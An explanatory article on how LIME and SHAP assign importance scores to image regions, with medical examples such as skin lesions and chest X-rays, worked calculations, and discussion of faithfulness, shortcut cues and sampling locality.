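# LIME and SHAP region importances, expert concepts and explanation-guided training

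## What a region explanation is and what experts mean by a concept

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For an image, both hide parts of the picture, record how the model's output changes, and give each part a score, usually shown as a heat map over the picture. Much of the work on these maps comes from medicine, where a typical deep learning model gives a diagnosis without reasons, and where doctors already have agreed terms for what those reasons should be. Researchers in this area study how the scores arise, why a highly scored part of an image may not match anything a specialist would name, and whether using explanations in training can improve a model.

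### A heat map over a skin lesion

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a dark mole through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that shows structures below the skin surface. A classifier, here a neural network trained on labelled photographs, returns a classifier score of 0.83 for "malignant". The score measures how strongly the model favours a class. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, that it does not directly measure how reliable the prediction is, because a model can give a high probability to a wrong answer. A second program now lays a heat map over the photograph, with a bright area on the left edge of the mole.

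It is tempting to read the bright area as "the cancer is here" or "the border is ragged here". What it supports is narrower, and the simplest method of this kind, occlusion, shows why. The program divides the picture into regions, each a set of pixels that it shows or hides as a whole. It covers the left-edge region with grey and runs the altered photograph through the classifier again. If the score drops from 0.83 to 0.52, the region receives an attribution of 0.31. Writing $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the photograph and $x_{-j}$ for the copy with region $j$ covered, the attribution is

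$$\phi_j = f(x) - f(x_{-j}).$$

So the bright area means only that covering these pixels with this grey lowered this score by 0.31. It doesn't show whether the pixels contain tumour, or which of their properties mattered (the colour, the sharp edge, a hair lying across them). An attribution is negative when covering a region raises the score.

A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per region, that marks which regions an altered copy of the image shows. With four regions, the mask (1, 0, 1, 1) hides the second and leaves the rest. Occlusion uses only masks with a single zero, while LIME and SHAP also use masks that hide several regions at once. LIME fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, and SHAP averages a region's effect over many combinations of the others. The scores can also depend on the replacement, meaning whatever fills a hidden region. For example, a flat grey patch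 on a mole produces an image unlike the photographs dermatologists take.

All three methods are post hoc, which Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, define as applying a separate procedure to an already trained model. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, for example by having it first predict named findings and then derive the diagnosis from them. Post hoc methods are more common in practice. Of 75 studies on MR, CT and PET imaging that de Vries, Zwezerijnen and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in radiology and nuclear medicine*, 54 used only post hoc methods, 17 used only built-in ones and four used both. Because a post hoc explanation comes from a different procedure than the prediction, either can be wrong while the other is right.

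### Querying a model and reading its gradients

Heat-map methods obtain their numbers in two ways. Query-based methods, which include occlusion, LIME and the general form of SHAP, send altered images into the classifier and record the resulting scores. They are model-agnostic, meaning they need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a hospital can run them on a commercial product whose weights the vendor keeps secret. But they are slow. According to Innani and colleagues, methods that sample random masks need thousands of model runs for one digitised tissue slide. Gradient-based methods need access to the network's weights to compute gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when some value in the network changes slightly. Grad-CAM, as Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, starts from the feature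 maps of a chosen layer, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each position. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and discards negative values. The result is a coarse map that software stretches over the photograph. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a neutral baseline image, often all zeros, to the real photograph, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. Its attributions add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. DeepSHAP, a faster variant of SHAP, does not fit neatly into the query-based group, since it approximates SHAP's values by passing signals backwards through the network.

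### What specialists name

An expert concept is a property that specialists name and use to reach a diagnosis. Only some concepts occupy one place in an image, which matters for any method that scores regions.

A radiologist can draw a line around a lung nodule, and a region could in principle coincide with it. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024) defines a nodule as a circumscribed, typically round opacity with an average diameter of at most 30 mm. An opacity is an area that attenuates X-rays more than its surroundings. Anything larger than 30 mm is called a mass, and a nodule smaller than 6 mm is called a micronodule. An outline of the nodule leaves out much of what a report would contain, such as whether the margin is smooth or spiculated (with small sharp projections radiating from it) and whether the nodule is solid or ground-glass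 (hazy). According to the glossary, radiologists agree poorly on that last distinction, both with one another and with their own earlier readings.

Dermatologists look for features that are harder to outline, such as a pigment network, which is a grid of pigmented lines around paler holes. On the reference site dermoscopedia, Kittler sets out the terms of the International Dermoscopy Society's third consensus conference and defines an atypical network as one whose lines vary more in colour, thickness and spacing and are arranged asymmetrically. This is the most common kind of irregular network, according to *Improving Automatic Melanoma Diagnosis Using Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Irregular Networks*. The irregularity is a property of the whole area, not of any single line, so a viewer has to compare many lines to notice it.

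An atypical network suggests melanoma but occasionally appears in a Spitz nevus, a usually benign mole (*Dermoscopic Criteria, Histopathological Correlates and Genetic Findings of Thin Melanoma*). Dermatologists therefore weigh it with other signs. In the seven-point checklist, summarised in *Cancer Diagnosis Using Deep Learning*, an atypical network earns two points and a lesion needs at least three to count as melanoma.

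On a chest X-ray, the usual measure of an enlarged heart is a relation between two widths. The cardiothoracic ratio divides the greatest width of the heart by the greatest inner width of the chest, and doctors commonly treat a ratio above 0.5 as a sign of enlargement. A heart 14 cm wide gives 0.47 in a chest of 30 cm and 0.52 in a chest of 27 cm: the heart is the same and the finding is different. The measurement is also less settled than its simplicity suggests. Danzer introduced the ratio in 1919, and Belde, Kettner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and comparison of measurement methods for determining the cardiothoracic ratio*, found eight ways of taking it across 38 studies. They applied the five reproducible ones to the X-rays of ten patients. For one patient the answers ran from 0.44 to 0.52, so the choice of method alone decided whether the heart counted as enlarged. (The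 same patient's CT scan gave 0.52.)

Specialists often record a concept without marking where it appears. For *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, 106 dermatologists from 14 European countries marked each of 11 features, such as an atypical network, as present or absent in each lesion. Anyone who wants to show such concepts on an image has to devise a way to draw each one. *SketchXplain* (2026) does this for the ABCD criteria for melanoma: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation and diameter. For colour, it highlights lesion pixels that lie more than one standard deviation from the lesion's mean in any colour channel. No particular pixels make a lesion large, so for diameter it traces the lesion's outline.

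### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Suppose the photograph of the mole also shows surgical ink markings on the skin beside it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports earlier work in which a model for telling moles from melanomas rated several benign moles as more suspicious when such markings lay next to them. The model's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly identifies as benign, dropped significantly.

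Suppose digitally erasing the ink lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.30, while altering the mole barely changes it. The classifier therefore depends on the ink. A heat map that is bright on the ink is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the output depends on. It is also implausible, meaning that it disagrees with what a human expects or has annotated, because a dermatologist expects the evidence to be in the mole. A map that is bright on the mole would be plausible but unfaithful. If the classifier depended on the mole instead, the map that is bright on the mole would be both plausible and faithful, and the map that is bright on the ink would be neither.

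Durak and colleagues consider the plausible but unfaithful map arguably the more worrying failure, because nobody can distinguish it by inspection from a plausible and faithful one. An implausible map at least prompts someone to check. They cite work by Adebayo and colleagues, who progressively replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones and found that several widely used methods still produced similar heat maps. Such maps follow edges and textures in the image, and in a medical photograph the strongest edges may well run around the lesion.

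Names for the distinction vary. Innani and colleagues use "causal validity" for whether changing a highlighted feature changes the prediction, and "causability" for whether the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding. They hold that clinical trust requires both, but researchers have rarely measured either. Durak and colleagues report a systematic review of 490 radiology studies published between January 2016 and January 2021, of which 179 included some form of explanation and only one assessed its quality with a formal measure. Without measurement, people tend to accept an explanation because it looks right. When two methods disagree about an image, for instance, a clinician may be inclined to keep the map that fits clinical intuition. Durak and colleagues warn against this because it builds confirmation bias into a tool meant for auditing.

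### Shortcuts

The ink is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. One of the better-documented medical cases also comes from dermatology. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Nauta and colleagues trained a standard image network on the public ISIC collection of skin photographs, some of which contain coloured elliptical patches. They pasted patches into images that had none and removed existing patches with inpainting, which fills a gap with generated content to match its surroundings. The classifier based its benign predictions partly on the patches, and pasting them into images of malignant lesions significantly increased misdiagnosis. Ink and patches have nothing to do with the biology of the lesion. Whether such an object pushes a model towards "malignant", as the ink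 did, or towards "benign", as the patches did, depends on which training photographs happened to contain it.

A heat map alone may not reveal whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. Many images in HAM10000, another public collection of skin lesions, have a ruler in the upper right corner. *CAMEO* (2026), a framework for diagnosing skin conditions, reports that Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, consistently highlights this ruler, and attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. If so, Grad-CAM++ could highlight the ruler even when the classifier ignores it. But the classifier might well be using it. *CAMEO* cites Bissoto and colleagues, who found that classifiers trained on skin images stayed accurate after the lesion had been cut out, so the information must have come from rulers, ink, hair or frame borders.

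*CAMEO* sets the attributions in that corner to zero. This is sensible for its purpose, which is to obtain lesion outlines for making new training images. As an explanation of the existing classifier, the cleaned map would be more plausible but no more faithful, because the classifier has not changed. Finding out whether the ruler matters requires covering it in the photograph and checking whether the score changes.

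## How LIME scores image regions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tried it on text and images. LIME hides several regions of an image at once, so it can detect evidence that occlusion, which covers one region at a time, can miss. Suppose a classifier returns "malignant" whenever it finds at least one of two dark spots. Hiding either spot alone leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion gives both an attribution of zero. LIME can credit both spots because it sometimes hides them together.

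### The objective

LIME produces a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier's outputs around one input. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as the solution of

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

As before, $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the photograph, and $G$ is a family of simple models, usually linear ones. The function $\pi_x$ gives more weight to altered copies that are close to the photograph. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate $g$ reproduces the classifier's outputs on those copies, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example the number of regions with a non-zero coefficient. A surrogate with more non-zero coefficients can match the classifier more closely but is harder to read.

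The surrogate's input is a mask of shown and hidden regions, not the pixels themselves, which keeps it readable but limits what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No combination of shown and hidden regions can convey that the tint of the whole picture matters. They also warn that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful where the classifier is strongly non-linear, and suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the user the result.

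### From photograph to heat map

The version of LIME that most people run on images differs somewhat from the 2016 method. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the steps and default settings of the commonly used version.

The software first divides the photograph into $d$ superpixels, which are regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or brightness. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates (three for colour, two for position) and groups points that lie close together. Suppose it divides the photograph of the mole into 50 regions.

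LIME then draws $n = 1{,}000$ random masks. In each mask, every region independently stays visible with probability 1/2. LIME fills each hidden region with that region's mean colour, so a mottled patch becomes flat. Users can choose another replacement, such as black. The classifier $f$ scores each altered copy $x_i$ of the image, giving the output $y_i = f(x_i)$.

Each copy receives a weight according to how close its mask is to the mask that shows everything. LIME measures this with the cosine distance, which here depends only on the share $t$ of regions that the mask hides. The distance is $1 - \sqrt{1-t}$ and the weight is

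$$\pi(t) = \exp\left(\frac{-(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the mask hides more of the picture. Its default value is 0.25.

Finally, LIME fits the surrogate by weighted ridge regression, which is weighted least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \,(y_i - \beta^\top z_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

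Here $z_i$ is the mask of copy $i$, with an extra 1 at the front so that $\beta_0$ is the intercept. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution of region $j$. If the left edge of the mole has a coefficient of 0.2, the surrogate's output is 0.2 higher with that edge visible than with it hidden. Users usually look at the five regions with the largest positive coefficients, though the software can also colour every region by its coefficient.

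The 2016 recipe differs at four points:

| Step | Ribeiro and colleagues | Default described by Garreau and Mardaoui |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a mask | Draw the number of visible regions uniformly, then pick regions at random | Keep each region with probability 1/2 |
| Replacement | Grey | The region's mean colour |
| Distance from the original | L2 (straight-line) distance | Cosine distance between masks |
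| Fitting | Select at most $K$ regions with the lasso, then use least squares | Ridge regression on all regions |

LIME explains one class at a time, so a photograph can have several maps. For a picture that combined a dog and an acoustic guitar, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Ribeiro and colleagues made a map for each class, with $K = 10$. The map for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, and they thought this was why the network made its mistake.

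### What "local" means

How local a LIME explanation is depends on which copies the masks produce and how much weight those copies carry. With 50 regions, a mask hides 25 on average, and about 97% of masks hide between 18 and 32. A copy with half its regions hidden has the weight

$$\pi(0.5) = \exp\left(\frac{-(1-\sqrt{0.5})^2}{0.125}\right) \approx 0.50.$$

So a half-obliterated photograph of the mole counts half as much as the intact one would. A copy with at most five regions hidden would have a weight of about 0.98 or more, but such copies almost never occur:

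$$P(\text{at most 5 of 50 hidden}) = \frac{1}{2^{50}}\sum_{s=0}^{5}\binom{50}{s} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-9}.$$

That is about two in a billion. Among 1,000 random masks, the chance of even one such copy is about two in a million.

The weights barely correct for this, because almost none of the copies are close to the original image. A copy with 18 regions hidden has a weight of 0.73 and one with 32 hidden has 0.28, but weighting only lowers the average number of hidden regions from 25 to about 24. LIME therefore describes the classifier's behaviour on heavily damaged images. For example, the coefficient for the left edge of the mole reflects what that edge adds to the classifier's output when flat patches cover about half of the other regions.

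This follows from the coin tosses. If the number of visible regions were drawn uniformly, as in the 2016 procedure, about 12% of copies would have at most five regions hidden.

Dividing the picture more finely makes the problem worse. With 200 regions, about 96% of masks hide between 43% and 57% of them, so nearly all the pictures the classifier receives are about half hidden. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that a network classified as a hyena with a probability of 99.46%. With 50 regions, the outputs on the altered copies varied enough for the heat map to single out part of the picture. As the number of regions rose to 200, the outputs became so similar that LIME had almost no variation to attribute to any region, and the coefficients became small and nearly equal.

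As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues draw a new probability between 0 and 1 for each mask and keep each region with that probability, which makes every number of visible regions equally likely. On the hyena, this gave maps that showed clearer differences between regions and highlighted much the same spot however finely they divided the picture. But they also multiply each copy's weight by a correction factor that offsets the oversampling of rare masks. With 50 regions, the factor for a copy with five hidden is about one ten-millionth. The regression therefore still has the same target as in ordinary LIME, and copies close to the original still have little influence. The clearer maps are also not necessarily more faithful, since the main measure of improvement is only how unequal the coefficients are.

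Tan, Tian and Li (2023) reach the same conclusion about locality in *GLIME* by measuring pixel distances. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, LIME's copies were typically about 0.7 times as far from the original as an all-black image would be. Their analysis of the weights does not apply to the default described above, because they assume a distance based on the number of hidden regions. Under that distance, a copy with 10 of 20 regions hidden has a weight of roughly $10^{-70}$, compared with 0.50 under the cosine distance.

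Tan and colleagues propose sampling close to the photograph, for example by adding random noise to it. This is more local, but slight noise only shows how the score responds to small changes in the pixels. A doctor looking at a map of the mole may instead want to know what would happen if the left edge were missing altogether, which is a large change. It seems fairer to say that LIME's copies are too damaged than that an explanation should always use the smallest possible changes.

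### What the coefficients converge to

Because the masks are random, two runs on the same photograph give somewhat different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, for a classifier with bounded outputs and without the ridge penalty, the coefficients approach a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. They argue that the penalty matters little when there are many more copies than regions.

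The number of copies that the theorem requires grows in proportion to $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$. At the default bandwidth, $e^{4/\nu^2}$ is $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$, so the theorem proves that a limit exists but does not guarantee that a run of 1,000 copies gets close to it. In practice, far fewer copies can be enough. Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, explained a network that detects tumour in small patches of lymph-node tissue. They repeated runs on the same image until the coefficients were consistent, and chose 10,000 copies. The average difference between runs was then typically between 0.0001 and 0.001, while the most relevant coefficients were typically between 0.5 and 0.9. This agreement shows that the coefficients have settled, but they still describe the damaged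 copies.

The limit is also linear in the model. If a hospital averages the probabilities from two classifiers, the combined system's LIME coefficients are the averages of the two classifiers' coefficients, provided that the regions and the replacement stay the same. In practice, this equality is approximate because of sampling noise and a small effect of the penalty.

The limit has its simplest form when the kernel, the function that sets the weights, is wide. As $\nu$ grows, every copy's weight approaches 1 and the coefficient of region $j$ becomes

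$$\beta_j = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\right).$$

Since half of all masks show region $j$, the overall mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$ lies midway between the mean with the region shown and the mean with it hidden. The formula is therefore the same as

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0],$$

which is the mean output with the region shown minus the mean output with it hidden. Occlusion makes the same comparison with the rest of the photograph intact, while LIME averages over copies in which each of the other regions has an even chance of being hidden.

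Suppose each of the two dark spots fills one region and the classifier returns 1 if it finds either. The output is then 1 in every copy that shows a given spot, but in only half of the copies that hide it, those where the other spot is visible. Wide-kernel LIME therefore gives each spot a coefficient of 0.5, whereas occlusion gave it zero.

A classifier that needs several regions at once produces the opposite pattern. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that returns 1 only if every pixel of a given shape is bright, with black as the replacement. If the shape crosses $p$ regions, each gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, because a copy that shows one of them has exactly that probability of showing all the others. The coefficients therefore halve if even a sliver of the shape falls in an extra region. They confirmed the formula on a handwritten digit with 1,000 copies. For a shape that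 crosses five regions, each coefficient is about 0.06 and the five add up to 0.31. Occlusion would give each region 1, because hiding any one of them makes the detector fail. A low LIME coefficient therefore does not show that a classifier can do without a region.

An experiment with text gives some evidence that hiding several parts at once helps. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited them to ten words per review so that they would know which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. These models were far simpler than an image network, for which nobody knows in advance which features matter.

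### The link to integrated gradients

For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a fixed number $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results, Garreau and Mardaoui obtain an exact limit at any bandwidth:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u (x_u - \bar x_u).$$

Here $J_j$ is the set of pixels in region $j$ and $\bar x$ is the photograph with every region replaced. A region that closely resembles its replacement therefore scores near zero, even if the classifier gives its pixels large weights.

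Neural networks are not linear, but a sufficiently smooth one may be close to linear between the replaced image and the original. The average gradient along the straight path between the two images can then take the place of $\lambda_u$, and the formula becomes the sum of a region's integrated gradients, with the replaced image as the baseline. For smooth models, LIME should therefore give each region a score close to this sum.

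Garreau and Mardaoui tested this by comparing the five highest-scoring regions from each method. They measured overlap as the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1. On 1,000 small images, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, two widely used networks. An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share two or three of their five regions, compared with an expected overlap of 0.05 for random choices. The coefficients themselves often differed considerably.

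The link does not hold for models that are not smooth. A random forest, for example, combines decision trees whose output jumps at thresholds and stays flat in between. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients give every region a score of zero, while LIME's scores can still reflect the jumps.

### The husky-and-wolf study

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME maps help people notice when a classifier relies on a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

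The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with LIME explanations and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background, and the majority decided.

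After seeing the maps, 3 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, down from 10, and 25 mentioned snow, up from 12. The maps very probably helped, but the study can't show by how much, because the same students answered the same questions twice about the same photographs, and no comparison group took a second look without the maps. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The shortcut was also unusually easy to recognise, since anyone can name snow in a photograph and see that it isn't part of the animal.

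## How SHAP scores image regions

LIME's coefficients need not add up to the change in the model's output. For the detector whose shape crosses five regions, they sum to 0.31, although showing those five regions raises the output from 0 to 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also objected that LIME's weights and penalty are chosen by rules of thumb. They listed properties that attributions should have and argued that only the Shapley values have them all. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group earns together.

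### A game between two regions

In Shapley's theory of cooperative games, a value function $v$ gives the payoff $v(S)$ that a group $S$ of players can obtain without the others. For an image, the players are usually its regions (though named concepts can also be players), and $v(S)$ is the classifier's score on a copy that shows only the regions in $S$.

Suppose a photograph has two regions, one containing a lesion and the other a ruler. The score for "malignant" is 0.10 with both regions hidden, 0.40 with only the lesion visible, 0.20 with only the ruler visible and 0.90 with both visible. What each region adds depends on which one appears first:

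| Order of appearance | Lesion adds | Ruler adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, then ruler | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ruler, then lesion | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A region's Shapley value is the average in the last row. With $M$ regions there are $M!$ orders, and it is easier to group them by which regions come before region $j$:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

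Here $N$ is the set of all regions, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ precede $j$.

The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.90 and 0.10, but they don't show how much of it comes from each region alone and how much from the two together. Alone, the lesion adds 0.30 and the ruler adds 0.10. The remaining 0.40 appears only when both are visible, and SHAP splits it equally, adding 0.20 to each region's value. Another classifier could score 0.60 for the lesion alone and 0.40 for the ruler alone, with the other two scores unchanged. It would have no joint effect, yet its Shapley values would also be 0.50 for the lesion and 0.30 for the ruler. Covering the ruler would lower the first classifier's score by 0.50 and the second's by 0.30.

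Occlusion measures these drops. For the first classifier, it gives the lesion 0.70 and the ruler 0.50, which add up to 1.20 because occlusion counts the joint effect twice. Wide-kernel LIME gives the same scores as SHAP when there are two regions, but its scores can differ when there are more. For the five-region detector, LIME gives each region about 0.06. SHAP gives each 0.20 because each is equally likely to be the last to appear and so complete the shape.

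### What the axioms settle

Lundberg and Lee's main requirement, local accuracy, is that the attributions plus the classifier's score with every region hidden equal its score for the photograph. They also require consistency, which means that if the classifier changes so that a region adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, that region's attribution must not fall. Finally, a feature missing from the original input must get zero, which has no effect for images because every region is present.

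These three properties determine the Shapley values only when combined with symmetry, which requires that two regions get the same attribution if they add the same amount to every combination. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample that works like a detector needing three regions at once. A method that always reveals the regions in the same order gives the last one an attribution of 1 and the others 0. This method satisfies all three properties, but the Shapley values are 1/3 each.

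The usual axioms also include additivity, which requires the attributions for a sum of two games to equal the sums of the attributions for each. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) question whether this axiom suits models that are not sums. If a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent and average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one has a far larger value than the rest. The axioms determine how to divide the credit, but they do not guarantee that the division is informative about such a model.

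Lundberg and Lee offered some evidence that people find this division natural. They asked 30 people to divide a "sickness score" between two symptoms. The score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither, and people had to divide the 2. In another task, 52 people divided money that three men had earned based on the best score any of them achieved. The most common answers matched SHAP much better than LIME or DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks. These results support SHAP as a way of sharing credit in simple stories, which is what Shapley designed his values for, but they are weaker evidence that the values help people understand an image classifier. In the sickness example, each symptom's Shapley value is +1, even though removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5.

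### Scoring pairs of regions

One answer to the hidden joint effect is to report it separately. The Shapley interaction index for regions $i$ and $j$ measures how much more they add together than they add separately, averaged over combinations of the other regions:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr].$$

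For the lesion and the ruler, this is 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40. An explanation could list 0.30 for the lesion alone, 0.10 for the ruler alone and 0.40 for the pair, which would show that the ruler matters mostly in combination with the lesion.

The sign of the interaction index can also distinguish classifiers that have the same Shapley values. The earlier classifier, which returns 1 if it finds at least one of two dark spots, gives each spot a Shapley value of 0.5. A classifier that returns 1 only if it finds both spots also gives each of them 0.5, so a SHAP map can't distinguish the two classifiers. The interaction index is −1 for the first classifier and +1 for the second.

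Scoring interactions between regions makes the explanation longer and harder to read. Fifty regions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and a heat map has no obvious way to show a score shared by two regions. With three or more regions, researchers also have to decide how the pair scores should account for effects that involve larger groups. *shapiq* (2024), which describes software for computing Shapley interactions, cites one proposal, the Faith-Shap index of Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar. Faith-Shap adds terms for groups of features to the linear surrogate and sets the scores so that the surrogate fits the model's outputs as closely as possible.

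### KernelSHAP and the cost of exact values

Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, KernelSHAP, is a weighted regression on masks like LIME's, without the penalty on large coefficients. The main difference is the weight of a mask that shows $s$ of the $M$ regions:

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

With four regions, the weights are

$$\pi(1) = \frac{3}{4 \cdot 1 \cdot 3} = 0.25, \qquad \pi(2) = \frac{3}{6 \cdot 2 \cdot 2} = 0.125, \qquad \pi(3) = \frac{3}{4 \cdot 3 \cdot 1} = 0.25.$$

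The formula gives infinite weight to the mask that hides everything and the mask that shows everything, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on those two images. It must return 0.10 with the lesion and the ruler both hidden and 0.90 with both visible, so their coefficients must add up to 0.80. Least squares then brings the surrogate as close as possible to the two remaining scores, 0.40 for the lesion alone and 0.20 for the ruler alone. The resulting coefficients are again 0.50 for the lesion and 0.30 for the ruler. With these coefficients, the surrogate returns 0.60 for the lesion alone and 0.40 for the ruler alone. Both values are 0.20 too high, and the joint effect appears only in these errors.

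The weights also change which damaged images most affect the scores. With 50 regions, about 27% of KernelSHAP's total weight (leaving out the two constraints) falls on masks that hide at most five of them. LIME hides each region with probability one half, so it produces such a mask only about twice in a billion draws. SHAP values therefore reflect the classifier's behaviour near the original photograph far more than LIME's coefficients do. But the weights are symmetric, so another 27% falls on masks that show at most five regions and replace almost all of the image.

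Computing exact Shapley values requires the score for every mask, and $M$ regions have $2^M$ masks. Four regions need 16 queries and ten need 1,024, but 50 need about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$, which would take over 35,000 years at 1,000 images per second. KernelSHAP therefore samples masks and fits the regression to the sample. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it reached a given accuracy with fewer queries than an older method that samples the orders in which features are added. LIME's estimates in those tests could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

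They also tested the methods on a network that reads handwritten digits, erasing the 20% of pixels that each method picked as most likely to turn an 8 into a 3. The closer a method came to the Shapley values, the more the network's output shifted towards 3. This directly tests whether the attributions predict the model's behaviour, but on only 20 images and one pair of digits.

KernelSHAP's constraints force the attributions to add up to the right total even when the individual values are inaccurate, so a correct sum doesn't show that it used enough masks. A better check is to repeat the run with different random masks and compare the maps.

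Some newer estimators avoid sampling, but they rely on structure that image networks usually lack. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes nearly exact Shapley values very quickly for "product games", in which a group's value is the product of one factor per feature. Another option is to train a separate network to predict the Shapley values in a single pass, which is fast enough to use during training.

### Grouping regions in a hierarchy

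Partition SHAP needs fewer queries because it considers only some of the orders in which parts of the image can appear. It divides the image into a hierarchy of blocks, by default by halving it repeatedly, and uses only orders in which all the parts of a block appear one after another. Averaging over those orders gives Owen values.

With four regions in two pairs, 8 of the 24 orders remain. While the regions of one pair are being revealed, the other pair is either fully hidden or fully visible, so the calculation needs 12 masks instead of 16. This difference grows quickly with the number of regions. For 64 regions in a balanced hierarchy, the exact Owen values need 2,732 masks, while the exact Shapley values need about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. When the software is limited to fewer masks, it doesn't divide some blocks, which is why these maps often look like patchworks of rectangles.

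Owen values differ from Shapley values because the hierarchy affects how the classifier's score is divided. For a detector that needs three regions at once, each region's Shapley value is 1/3. If the hierarchy pairs the first two regions, the pair and the third region each get 1/2, and the individual scores become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The third region scores twice as much as each of the others only because of the pairing, since the detector needs all three equally. In a photograph of a mole, the hierarchy's cuts are straight lines unrelated to the lesion, so a difference in score between neighbouring blocks may come from the cuts rather than the classifier.

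### Variants that read the network

KernelSHAP and partition SHAP are model-agnostic. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP need access to the network itself, although medical papers often call all four simply "SHAP".

| Variant | What it needs | How it obtains the scores |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | The model's outputs | Fits a weighted regression to outputs on sampled masks |
| Partition SHAP | The model's outputs | Computes Owen values over a hierarchy of blocks |
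| DeepSHAP | The network's layers | Passes contributions backwards, layer by layer |
| GradientSHAP | The network's gradients | Averages gradients at points between background images and the photograph |

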